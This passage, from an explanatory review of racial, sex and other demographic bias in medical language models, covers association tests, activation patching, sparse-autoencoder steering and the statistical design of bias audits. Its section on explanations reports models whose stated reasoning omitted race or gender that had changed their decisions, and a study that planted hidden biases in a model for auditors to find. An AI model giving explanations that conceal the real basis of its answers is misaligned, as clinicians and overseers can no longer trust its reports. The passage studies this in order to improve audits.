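For each of the 50 cases, the researchers ran the male and female versions ten times each, kept the five diagnoses with the best median rank for each sex, and compared the two lists. The overlap is the number of diagnoses on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five that share four diagnoses have an overlap of 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. ChatGPT's average was 0.66, so typically only one or two of the five diagnoses differed. The measure treats a change in the last diagnosis, which might be harmless, the same as a missing heart attack, which might be dangerous.

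The researchers did not report how much two lists for the same sex would differ, so we don't know how much of the difference between the lists for men and women was due to chance. Chance probably doesn't explain all of it, because ChatGPT's lists still differed at the lowest randomness setting. But the remaining difference may reflect the model's sensitivity to any small change in the text, rather than a particular association with men or women.

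A model can decline to guess a patient's sex and, without contradiction, use it once the note states it. Doctors should do both in many cases, although Tsintsiper and colleagues chose cases in which sex should not have affected the initial diagnosis. Their results show that a model's caution about guessing a patient's sex is a poor guide to how it behaves when the sex is stated. The study included no base models, so it does not show what safety training contributed.

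### Do association scores predict decisions?

Researchers disagree about whether a high association score means a model will make biased decisions. Bai and colleagues found a link in GPT-4. They had it complete a word test and then make a related decision, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a management workshop and who should lead one on weddings. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If a score of 0 meant a 50% chance of such a decision, a score of 1 would mean a 73% chance.

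But GPT-4 did both tasks in response to a single prompt, so its word choices were already part of the text when it made the decision. It may simply have stayed consistent with what it had just written, so the result is weak evidence about a model that gets a medical question without a word test first. The researchers combined the tasks so they could pair each association score with a decision, much as psychologists compare two measurements of the same person.

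The decisions also involved comparing two people. When GPT-4 judged one person at a time, it was less biased, though not unbiased. For example, it said in 91% of cases that a female student should study science. A doctor usually asks about one patient, so the result for one person may be more relevant.

Jia and colleagues looked for the same link in medicine, using ten models and 24 sets of medical stereotypes. GPT-4o scored 0.997 for associating Black patients with words such as "non-compliant" and white patients with words such as "compliant". In one decision task, models had to invent a Black and a white patient and say which was "adherent" and which "resistant". GPT-4o wrote that the Black patient had "expressed distrust", and then labelled him resistant. The task is close to another word-association test, since the model had no medical facts to decide from and did not recommend a treatment.

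According to the abstract, stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices, but the published odds ratios show the opposite. For DeepSeek's standard model, they were below 1 in all six categories. The ratio for race was 0.166, which, taken literally, means that a one-point higher association score corresponded to about one-sixth the odds of a stereotypical decision. Jia and colleagues suggest that strong biases trigger safety filters while weaker ones get past them. Accidentally reversing the coding of one variable would produce the same pattern, so this analysis can't establish whether their explanation is right.

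Their averages show more clearly that associations and decisions can differ. On scales where zero means no bias, socioeconomic status had an average association score of 0.56 but a decision score of only 0.12, the lowest of the six categories. For health insurance, GPT-4o had the maximum association score of 1.0 and a decision score of −0.16, slightly against the stereotype. Religion had a low association score of 0.18 but the highest decision score, 0.40. Anyone using association scores to decide which categories to check first would have put religion near the bottom.

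The score is also easy to change. Telling DeepSeek's standard model to be fair and impartial reduced its score for patient race from 0.945 to 0.048. Jia and colleagues tried the instruction only on the word test, so it is unclear whether the model's medical decisions would improve too.

Some evidence suggests that associations and biased decisions occur together. In Hofmann and colleagues' experiments, the models that tied negative adjectives to African American English also sentenced hypothetical murderers to death more often when the murderers spoke it (27.7% against 22.8%). But a general negative association doesn't predict what form a medical bias will take. In the mixed emergency cases, GPT-4o recommended mental health assessments more often for transgender men, while the models tested on dizziness recommended them less often for Black transgender women. Either change could be harmful,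 and a hospital could not predict which to expect from a score for how often a model pairs "transgender" with negative words.

Psychologists have a similar dispute about the human test. Apsel and Jones describe a shift from explaining its scores by hidden personal attitudes towards explaining them by patterns in a person's surroundings. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2022) describes such patterns in ordinary language. For example, words for women occur near nursing words more often than words for men do. A language model can pick up the same patterns in pretraining, whether or not they later affect its advice.

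Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the predictive value of these scores is debated and recommend using them as a first sign of a possible problem. A high score is a good reason to test a model's decisions about that group, but the results for religion suggest that a low score doesn't make the test unnecessary.

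## Can a model's explanations or internal states reveal the bias?

A doctor who suspects that a model has used a patient's race can ask it to explain its answer. Anyone who can run the model on their own computers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while producing the answer. In medical experiments, researchers have found associations in these numbers that the written explanations left out, but removing the associations has been much harder than finding them.

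A model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and each token has its own activations at every layer. A token's activations also carry information from earlier in the text. For example, in a request for a case of multiple sclerosis, the activations for "sclerosis" can already encode the sex of the patient the model is about to invent.

### Copying activations from one prompt to another

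If a model's activations differ between male and female patients, they encode the patient's sex, but that information may not affect the model's answer. *Activation patching* tests whether it does. Researchers save some of the model's activations from one prompt, then run the model on a second prompt and replace the activations at a chosen point with the saved ones. If the answer to the second prompt changes, the copied activations must affect it.

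Ahsan and colleagues used this method to find where OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, represents a patient's sex and race. Given the same kind of request that had produced GPT-4's skewed patients, OLMo made 98% of its sarcoidosis patients and 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients women. The researchers ran it on the sentence "The patient is Male", saved the activations for "Male", and inserted them into the request for a vignette, trying one layer and one token at a time. They scored each attempt by

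rewrite score = (*p*\* − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model calls the patient male without the patch and *p*\* is the probability with it. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it made a male patient certain. A patch that raised the probability from 6% to 53% would score 0.5.

Averaged over six diseases, the score was highest at layer 18, in the middle of the model, on the last piece of the disease's name. Inserting the saved activations there at their original strength did not make the patients male, but doubling them did in all 1,000 vignettes for each of two diseases, and the text remained fluent. The activations for "prostate", taken from a request about prostate cancer, worked equally well, so the model represents sex even when a disease only implies it. At a higher strength, they also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about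 nurses, secretaries and other workers.

This result calls for caution because the activations had to be doubled, making the patch stronger than anything the model had produced by itself. The patch shows one place from which the patient's sex can be controlled, which may not be the only place the model normally uses. The reverse test is more convincing because it used activations at their original strength. Patching in activations from a request about pre-eclampsia raised the share of women among colon cancer patients from 8% to 96%.

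OLMo made 69% of its sarcoidosis patients Black, compared with about 38% of real American patients, and 74% of its hepatitis B patients Asian, compared with about 21%. Race was harder to locate in the model than sex. Patches affected the patient's race at an early layer and several middle ones, and on more than one token. Patching a single layer affected race less than it had affected sex, even with stronger activations. Patching a block of neighbouring layers had a larger effect, which suggests that the model spreads information about race more widely than information about sex.

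Patching can also make a clean counterfactual pair, since both versions of the note contain the same words. Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, none of which mentioned depression, and replaced words such as "she" and "Mrs." with neutral ones. They then inserted male or female activations and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. They did the same for race with activations from "The patient is Black" and "The patient is White".

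| How the model received the trait | Women minus men | Black minus white |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted into the activations | 3.5 points | 8.25 points |
| Stated in the prompt | 3.6 points | 4.3 points |

The figures show how much more often OLMo answered that the patient was at risk. The gap for sex was about the same with patching as with a written label, which is some evidence that the two methods measure the same thing. The gap for race was nearly twice as large with patching. An unstated race might influence the model more than a stated one, as the tests of hidden associations would suggest, but the evidence is weak because the patched result for race is an average over four wordings of the question, with a spread of 5.8 points, and the comparison with stated race used only one wording.

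### A feature for Black identity

With patching, researchers have to decide in advance which trait to insert and which outcome to check. A *sparse autoencoder* can reveal associations that nobody thought to test. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of simpler patterns:

activations ≈ *b* + *z*₁*w*₁ + *z*₂*w*₂ + *z*₃*w*₃ + …

Each *w* is a fixed pattern of numbers called a feature, each *z* is the strength of that feature at a given token, and *b* is a constant. There may be many thousands of features, but training keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few features are active at once. A person can often name a feature by reading the passages where it is strongest.

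*Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) applied existing sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features to Google's small open models Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The public labels for these features came from general text and often made no sense in medicine. For example, a feature labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs was active in hospital notes about heart valve replacement. The researchers therefore had Llama 3.1 70B write new labels based on hospital discharge summaries.

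To find features related to race, they trained a simple classifier to predict whether a patient was Black or white from how strongly each feature was active in the discharge summary. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African-American". This feature alone had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, where 0.5 is chance.

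The feature also responded to pregnancy complications that are more common in Black women, such as high blood pressure. That could reflect sound medical knowledge. But the passages that activated it most also included mentions of cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and a fight with the police. These passages are a selection of the strongest examples, so they don't show how often the feature responds to a mention of cocaine. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature that responded to a similar mixture in gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI.

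An association inside the model might have no effect on its answers, so the researchers tested the feature by steering. They gave the Gemma models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. They then asked again while strengthening the feature:

new strength = old strength + *α* × strength of the most active feature

where *α* sets how hard to steer. They repeated the test with a feature for white identity. The table shows the change in the share of patients whom the model judged at risk, where a change of 1 would mean going from none of the patients to all of them.

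| Model | Black feature strengthened | White feature strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.51 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.80 | +0.09 |

These very large effects probably overstate what the word "Black" in a note would do. The researchers chose *α* on a separate set of 100 summaries, looking for a high share of "yes" answers while the text stayed fluent, which favoured settings with a large effect. The feature also responds to violence and drug use, so strengthening it may add some of each, as if the note included a history of gunshot wounds.

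The comparison with the white feature is uneven because the two features come from different layers. In the middle layers, where the Black feature was, the researchers found only features that responded to any use of "white", including "white blood cells". They therefore took the white feature from a much later layer, which leaves the model fewer steps to turn a patient's race into a judgment about behaviour. Steering with it still made the models describe 80% to 100% of the patients as white. The experiment is good evidence that Gemma 2 represents Black identity together with violence and that this mixture can change a prediction, but it is weaker evidence about how large the bias is in ordinary use.

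### Trying to remove the association

If one feature carries a stereotype, setting its strength to zero might remove the bias. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this on invented patients, generating 500 vignettes for each condition. They compared this method with instructing the model to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes.

| Condition and model | Black patients, no change | With instruction | With feature removed |
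|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse, 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy, 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids, 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature reduced the skew more than the instruction did in all three cases. The researchers treat a lower share as better, which is reasonable when it starts at 99%, but they did not compare the results with the real share of Black patients. Fibroids and high blood pressure in pregnancy are more common in Black women, so reducing the share too far would make the vignettes less accurate.

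The method did much worse on tasks closer to clinical work. The models judged from real hospital summaries whether a patient was at risk of one of the three conditions, or decided whether to offer a painkiller in the Q-Pain cases. Each case had a Black and a white version. Before any change, race had a modest but statistically significant effect in all five combinations of task and model. For fibroids, the odds of being judged at risk were about 67% higher for Black patients. In the pain cases, the smaller model favoured Black patients, but with the larger model their odds of being offered the drug were about 18% lower.

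The researchers then removed every feature they could link to race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. This had no effect on the racial gap in three of the five combinations and reduced it slightly in the other two. For fibroids, Black patients' odds of a "yes" would still be almost 60% higher. Removing the features from five layers instead of one didn't help noticeably. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five, although on cocaine abuse it overcorrected, so the models leaned towards "yes" for white patients.

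Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a model represents race in a few features when asked to invent a patient, but mixes it with medical concepts when processing a long clinical note. If so, completely removing race from the model's representation of a note would also remove some medical information.

A different way of editing activations has worked better outside medicine. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models résumés that differed only in the applicant's apparent race or gender. With realistic details about the employer, four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters favoured Black applicants, by up to 11 percentage points, despite instructions not to discriminate. The researchers calculated the average activations for Black and white people in a separate set of examples, and took the difference as the direction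 in which the model represents race. They then moved all activations to the midpoint along that direction:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *m*)*u*

Here *v* is the original list of activations, *u* is the direction, *v*·*u* measures how far the activations lie along it, and *m* is the midpoint between the two groups. This adjustment kept the bias below 2.5 points in every test, including one where the only hint of the applicant's race was membership of a college's alumni network. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

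Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer, which may explain why their method worked and removing features from one to five layers did not. Their problem was also easier, because an employer never needs to know an applicant's race. A medical model edited this way might no longer recommend the genetic test that some patients of Asian ancestry need before taking carbamazepine. Nobody appears to have tried the method on clinical notes.

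In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) intervened on the individual neurons of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Neurons are the smallest computing units in a model. The researchers used sentences from real hospital notes that either stated the patient's race or only hinted at it, such as by mentioning a Spanish interpreter. They looked for neurons whose output pointed in the same direction as the model's representation of a racial group, and checked which words each neuron made more likely. Direct mentions led mostly to neurons that promoted group names such as "Asian", while hints led mostly to neurons that promoted place names such as Russia, Haiti and Vietnam. One Qwen neuron for Black identity promoted the words "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation".

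The models then had to guess a patient's race from a hint alone. Llama called 395 of 537 white patients Asian. Qwen made the same mistake 27 times, and Mistral wrongly called 16 white patients Black. For these misclassified patients, Hu and colleagues reversed the effect of the neurons associated with the wrong answer, so that they made that answer less likely. Reversing the neurons for group names eliminated the original mistake in all three models, and at the best setting 75% to 100% of the answers became correct. Reversing the neurons for places and languages left part of the bias.

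The abstract's emphasis on substantial remaining bias is accurate only for the second set of neurons. The success with the first set is less impressive than it sounds, because all the patients in this test were white and the models had only three groups to choose from. Blocking the word "Asian" leaves two options, one of which is correct, and might cause mistakes about patients who really are Asian. At the highest strength, Qwen failed to give a valid answer 63% of the time. The models were also only guessing a patient's race, so the results don't show whether reversing these neurons would change a diagnosis or treatment.

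All of these methods require access to a model's activations, which in practice means a model with open weights, whose developer has published the numbers needed to run it. A hospital that sends its notes to a commercial model can't use these methods, although the model's developer could. Researchers have also tested the medical interventions only on small models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models may represent race differently, and researchers have to find a feature again in each new model.

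### What the explanations leave out

Almost any model, including commercial ones, can produce a written explanation, so explanations would be the more practical check if they were truthful. In the belligerence experiment, Ahsan and Wallace told the models to answer "Yes" or "No" and then give their reasoning. They searched the reasoning for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none in any answer from either model. In one case, Gemma's answer changed from "No" to "Yes" after the steering, and it justified the new answer by citing the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

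This fits earlier evidence. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that features of a prompt can steer a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Ahsan and Wallace call their result a particularly striking example of this.

The models' failure to cite race as a reason may be less striking than it seems, because the researchers had inserted race into the activations and not into the note. The models were supposed to judge the patient "based on the note", and most of the notes didn't mention race. The models could have cited their own answers, since the prompt made them begin by stating the patient's race, and after steering they usually wrote that the patient was African American. Still, an explanation based only on the note would have left race out. The models also gave their reasons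 after the answer, so they were justifying a decision already made, not showing the steps that led to it. A fairer test would put the trait in the text and ask for the reasoning before the answer.

Karvonen and Marks found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o never mentioned race or gender when explaining their decisions about résumés, even under conditions where those decisions were measurably biased. They also examined the longer reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet on 63 résumés for which changing the applicant's race or gender had reversed the decision, and it never mentioned either trait. All the prompts warned against discrimination, though, which may have discouraged the models from mentioning these traits.

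In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for factors that change models' decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions but that the models rarely give as reasons. They found such factors in all seven models they tested, with effects of about 2 to 6 percentage points. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related factor in 6% of its ordinary answers, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. Some of Grok's remarks dismissed the trait as irrelevant, so a mention doesn't prove that the trait affected the decision. Training a model to reason at length did not seem to make it more open about these factors. On loans, Arcuschin and colleagues found almost no difference between a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same family.

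A more basic problem with medical explanations is that the model's answer may not depend on them. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited medical exam questions by changing the patient's age or sex, reversing a finding, or swapping words such as "mild" and "severe". In the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of these edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer. After one edit, a model responded to a question about preventing chronic mountain sickness with an explanation about the acute form. Accuracy also stayed about the same when the researchers damaged the written reasoning and let the model continue from it.

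Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was usually acceptable. A good explanation can also leave out a detail that makes no difference. But if a model can reach the same answer with damaged reasoning, reasoning that doesn't mention race is poor evidence that race played no part. Exam questions may be an extreme case, because a model can often answer them without working through the steps.

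*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) provides the most direct medical test. The researchers planted known biases in Llama 3.1 8B by training some versions to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more often in women, others to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and others to choose low doses for Asian patients. The training rewarded only the choice of answer and included no reasoning. The researchers then asked for step-by-step reasoning on cases that stated the relevant demographic trait, and had another model check whether the reasoning behind each biased answer relied on that trait.

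| Planted bias | Versions tested | Reasoning cited the trait | Biased answer chosen before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian patient, low dose | 61 | 79% | 26% |
| Woman, rheumatoid arthritis | 59 | 44% | 4% |
| Young patient, aggressive treatment | 43 | 9% | 30% |

So explanations sometimes do mention the trait when the note gives the model something to cite. The final column shows that the original model already chose some of the "biased" answers, presumably for other reasons, and in those cases reasoning that leaves out the trait may be accurate. This can't explain much of why explanations omit sex, because the original model chose rheumatoid arthritis in only 4% of those cases and the trained versions did so in at least 75%. It can explain some of the omissions of age, but probably not most of them.

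The figure for race may be high partly because the planted bias sounds like medicine. In one answer, the model wrote that because the patient was from Asia, "genetic differences may affect the metabolism" of the drug. A prediction that a Black patient will become violent has no medical-sounding justification, so a model may be less likely to write it down. This explanation is a guess, and deliberately planted biases may also behave differently from those a model learns in pretraining.

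Wang and colleagues then had another model investigate each version without being told which bias it had. This investigator could question the version and read its reasoning, and in some runs it could also use one of three internal tools. One showed the active features of a sparse autoencoder, another translated activations into the words they were likely to produce, and a third steered the version towards honesty. Without the tools, the investigator did better on versions whose reasoning cited the trait more often. All three tools improved its results for the race bias, which the explanations already revealed most often. Steering towards honesty made its results worse for the age bias, which the explanations almost never revealed. In one run, steering caused the version to mention lithium, a drug that was not in the note, and the investigator spent the whole run on a supposed bias about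 bipolar disorder without testing the patient's age.

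## How should an audit for subtle bias be designed?

A model's explanations and internal states don't reliably reveal this kind of bias, so an audit has to rely mainly on comparing answers. If a model changes its answer when only the patient's race changes, the cause may be a stereotype, a sound medical distinction, or random variation between runs. A good audit separates these possibilities, which requires the auditor to make several choices before seeing any results.

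### Choosing the decision and the acceptable answers

The first step is to pick a decision that the model will help make in practice, such as whether to order a drug screen for a patient with chest pain. Auditors should also give the model criteria for the decision, because vague questions may produce unstable answers. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a model make six yes-or-no decisions ten times each for 16 invented patients. Its answers varied most on whether to be cautious about controlled substances, a decision for which the researchers gave no criteria.

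Clinicians should then use published guidelines to decide which answers are acceptable for each case. Many cases have more than one. This lets the auditor distinguish a change between two acceptable answers from a change to a clinical error. FairMedAgent, the testing software that Bellibatlu and colleagues released, can count only the changes between two acceptable answers. That count leaves out the most serious result, where the patient's race leads the model to give an unacceptable answer, so an audit should report both kinds of change. Neither count would detect a model that undertreats everyone equally.

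Getting experts to agree on what is acceptable is hard. When Bellibatlu and colleagues published, one geriatrician had reviewed four of their draft ranges, two of them outside her specialty, so they used none of the ranges in their results. The audit *AgentFairBench* (2026) reports that experts agreed on 67% of its labels for triage decisions, compared with 88% for hiring and 92% for lending.

The audit should also use cases in which the model's decision can vary. A model that offers everyone an opioid, as some did in the pain audit, can't show a bias in who gets one. A short pilot will identify the cases in which the model's answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no.

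### Listing the justified differences

Next, the auditor should write down where medicine justifies treating groups differently, as with the gene test before carbamazepine. Each exemption should allow a difference in only one direction. The list in FairMedAgent allows earlier follow-up and more referrals for patients with limited English, but not later follow-up or fewer referrals. It has no exemption for insurance in decisions about pain relief or urgency. It has none for age either, because older patients can be harmed both by too little urgency and by too much intervention at the end of life. Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote the list themselves, and no clinician reviewed it.

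Outside experts can check such a list by judging whether two matched questions call for different answers. For *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026) asked three palliative care physicians to judge 84 pairs of questions about seriously ill patients. The patients in each pair differed in ethnicity, age, diagnosis or a combination of these. In 91% of their ratings, the physicians said the answers should not differ, and all three said so for 67 of the 84 pairs.

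Chance could explain much of this agreement. If each physician had said "should not differ" about a random 91% of the pairs, all three would have said it about roughly 63 of them. The physicians agreed that justified differences are rare, but not on which pairs have them. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, which used the same kind of question, found that health equity experts were more likely than physicians to say that the ideal answers should differ. An auditor should therefore ask more than one kind of expert and report the disputed pairs separately.

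### Writing matched cases

The two versions of a case must differ only in the patient trait being tested, which is easy to get wrong. Purkayastha and colleagues added a phrase such as "A 45-year-old white male presents with" to the start of exam questions. One of those questions was about a 25-year-old woman, so the edited version introduced the patient as a man and then described a woman. If the model's answer changes, the cause may be that contradiction rather than race.

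Bellibatlu and colleagues corrected a less obvious mistake in an early version of their cases. They had added the words "with limited English proficiency" to some patients' descriptions and nothing to the others, so the descriptions also differed in length. In the final version, every description includes either "full English" or "limited English".

An audit must also show every case with every group, so that differences between cases aren't mistaken for bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models job applications, credit files and emergency cases under different names. In a side test with reworded instructions, the models seemed to rate Black job applicants 0.32 points lower than white ones on a five-point scale. But an error in the schedule had attached Black names to weaker applications, with an average baseline rating of 2.96 compared with 3.39.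 When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

The cases should range from clear ones, which show whether a trait can override strong evidence, to borderline ones, which show what the model does when either answer is defensible. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' study, the main model gave the same answer all ten times for 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision.

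### Choosing the cues

An audit should state the patient's demographic trait in some versions of a case and only imply it in others, because different cues for the same group can lead to opposite conclusions. Possible cues include names, dialect, preferred language and the wording of earlier notes, and the best ones are those that will appear in the hospital's own records.

Each group needs several names. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40, five for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They repeated their analysis leaving out one name at a time to check that no single name was responsible for the result. Even a large set of names doesn't isolate race. *AgentFairBench* warns that names also suggest social class, and that Hispanic names may suggest that someone is an immigrant. If a model responds to names but not to stated race, one of these other associations could be the reason.

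Some versions of the prompt should contain a detail that can't matter. In their pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues used a white man with private insurance as the reference patient. They compared him with patients who had a different eye colour, an invented nationality or a real demographic difference, and they also ran the reference prompt a second time.

| Change from the reference patient | Decisions that changed, out of 24 |
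|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Eye colour | 2 |
| Invented nationality | 1 |
| Black woman on Medicaid | 6 |
| White man with limited English | 4 |
| Black man | 3 |
| White woman | 1 |
| White man on Medicaid | 0 |

Without the first row, the six changes for the Black woman could have looked like evidence of bias. The pilot can't rule out bias either, because it used only four cases and ran each version once. The researchers also found that they had reworded one of the reference patient's prompts partway through, which may have added to the changes in every row.

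### Measuring the instability floor

The *instability floor* is how often a model's answer changes when the prompt stays the same. To measure it, an auditor runs an unchanged prompt several times and counts the pairs of runs that disagree. With *k* yes answers in *R* runs,

floor = *k*(*R* − *k*) ÷ [*R*(*R* − 1) ÷ 2]

One yes in ten runs, for example, gives 9 disagreeing pairs out of 45, or 20%.

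Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the floor for a clinical agent, a model that works through a case in several steps, from triage and tests to prescribing and referral. For their main model, 374 of 4,320 pairs disagreed, a floor of 8.7%. The floor ranged from 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled substances, so an auditor needs a separate floor for each decision. They then tested five more models on the same cases.

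| Model | Floor | Least stable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | Controlled-substance caution |
| Claude Sonnet | 6.7% | Controlled-substance caution |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (main model) | 8.7% | Controlled-substance caution |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | High urgency |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | High urgency |
| Phi-3 mini | 23.7% | Referral |

The two smallest models of known size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 mini, are at opposite ends of the table, so knowing a model's size is no substitute for measuring it. The figures describe each model at its default settings, and the researchers couldn't confirm which Claude models the service had used. The sample of sixteen cases is also small, and an earlier attempt with four cases put the main model's floor at 13.6%.

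A high noise floor doesn't make group averages unreliable, because random changes largely cancel out. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that the *Nature Medicine* study reran 100 of its emergency cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions.

### Why a flip rate at the floor doesn't prove fairness

Many audits report the flip rate, the share of counterfactual pairs in which the decision changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues show mathematically why a model can be unfair even if its flip rate is no higher than its floor.

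Suppose the model orders a drug screen with probability *p* for the white version of a case and *q* for the Black version. Two runs of the white version disagree if one is yes and the other no, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For the Black version, the floor is 2*q*(1 − *q*). An audit that runs each version once will see a change with probability

flip rate = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*

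The average of the two floors is *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*². Subtracting this from the flip rate leaves *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*², which equals (*p* − *q*)². Therefore

expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (*p* − *q*)²

If the model treats both versions alike, the last term is zero and the flip rate equals the floor. A small difference in treatment barely raises the flip rate above the floor, because the last term is the square of that difference.

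Suppose a model orders a drug screen for 30% of white patients and 40% of Black patients with the same findings. The floors are 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 and 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, which average 0.45. The flip rate is 0.45 + 0.1² = 0.46. One in ten Black patients gets an extra drug screen because of race, but the flip rate is only one percentage point above the average floor. Even an auditor who knew both floors exactly would need almost 20,000 pairs to detect that difference reliably.

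Measuring the floor for only one group can make the result look even better. If the auditor had measured it only for Black patients, the flip rate of 0.46 would be below the floor of 0.48, even though the model is biased.

### Testing the direction of the changes

The bias is much easier to detect from the direction of the changes. Suppose the auditor has 500 different cases and runs both versions of each case once, with the same probabilities as before. The model orders the screen only for the Black patient in about 140 pairs (0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28) and only for the white patient in about 90 (0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18). In the other 270 pairs, the decisions agree.

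*McNemar's test* ignores the pairs that agree and asks whether the rest are split more unevenly than chance would explain. If race made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. In 230 tosses, a split of 140 to 90 or worse would occur only about once in 800 attempts. The usual approximation gives

(140 − 90)² ÷ (140 + 90) = 10.9

and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. About 360 pairs would be enough to detect this bias 80% of the time.

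The test needs many different cases, because repeated runs of one case are not independent. An auditor who repeats runs should average them within each case, as the pain audit did, and then test the averages. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran simulations based on their main model's answers. A shift of 10 percentage points in every case gave a significant result 94% of the time with 300 cases, 44% with 100 and less than 1% with 16.

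McNemar's test fails when a trait raises the chance of a decision in some cases and lowers it in others. When the researchers simulated a rise of 10 percentage points in half the cases and an equal fall in the rest, the test detected the effect only about 5% of the time, even with 300 cases. Such opposing effects could easily occur in medicine, since homelessness raised mental health referrals in mixed emergency cases but lowered them in cases of dizziness. The best protection is probably to decide in advance which complaints to test separately. Repeated runs could in principle reveal the effect in each case, but detecting a difference between 30% and 40% in a single case would take about 350 runs of each version.

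### Handling many comparisons

A typical audit makes dozens of comparisons between groups and decisions, so a few may look significant by chance. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36.

They used the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It ranks the results from the smallest *p*-value to the largest, where a *p*-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there is no real difference. The procedure compares the result in position *k* with

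(*k* ÷ number of comparisons) × 5%

The procedure finds the last result that falls below its threshold and accepts that result and all those ranked before it. With 36 comparisons, the smallest *p*-value must be below about 0.0014 to pass by itself. The drug-screen example, at about 0.0012, would just pass. The auditor should name the most important comparison before collecting any data, to avoid the temptation to present the largest difference as the main finding.

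None of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 comparisons remained significant after the correction. They tested whether a reversal found in an earlier study of charitable aid also occurs in hiring, lending and triage. In that study, models favoured applicants from minorities when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran made 40,726 requests to GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 and a Qwen3.5 model, and did not find the reversal in any of the three settings. The models rated job applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with white names on the five-point scale, about half the difference in the earlier study, but this was significant only before the correction.

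### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

The auditor should report the size of each difference with a confidence interval, which is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. A hospital can learn far more from these than from a statement that the difference is "significant." In the drug-screen example, the difference is 10 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 16.

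To argue that a model is fair, the auditor needs an *equivalence test* like the one in the pain audit, with a margin set beforehand on clinical grounds. The model passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between groups lies inside the margin. Passing can require a large sample. If an audit of 500 pairs found that the model ordered the screen for 35% of each group, the interval would extend about 5 points either side of zero. Showing equivalence within 2 points would take more than 3,000 pairs.

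Vohra and Ravikiran set their margins at the differences found in the charitable aid study, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. In hiring, the ratings data ruled out a difference that large for Black applicants, but the rankings data did so only after the researchers saw the first result and decided to collect 12,000 more ranked applications. In triage, the ratings differed by only 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.021. The triage rankings were much less precise and could reliably detect only a difference of 0.23 places or more, so names might still affect a model that ranks waiting patients against each other.

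The researchers also planted differences in the triage rankings to test whether their method would find them. The method measured a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It measured differences of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but couldn't distinguish either from zero. Every audit should include a check like this, because an audit that can't find a bias of known size can't support a claim that there is none.

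### Effects of the audit itself

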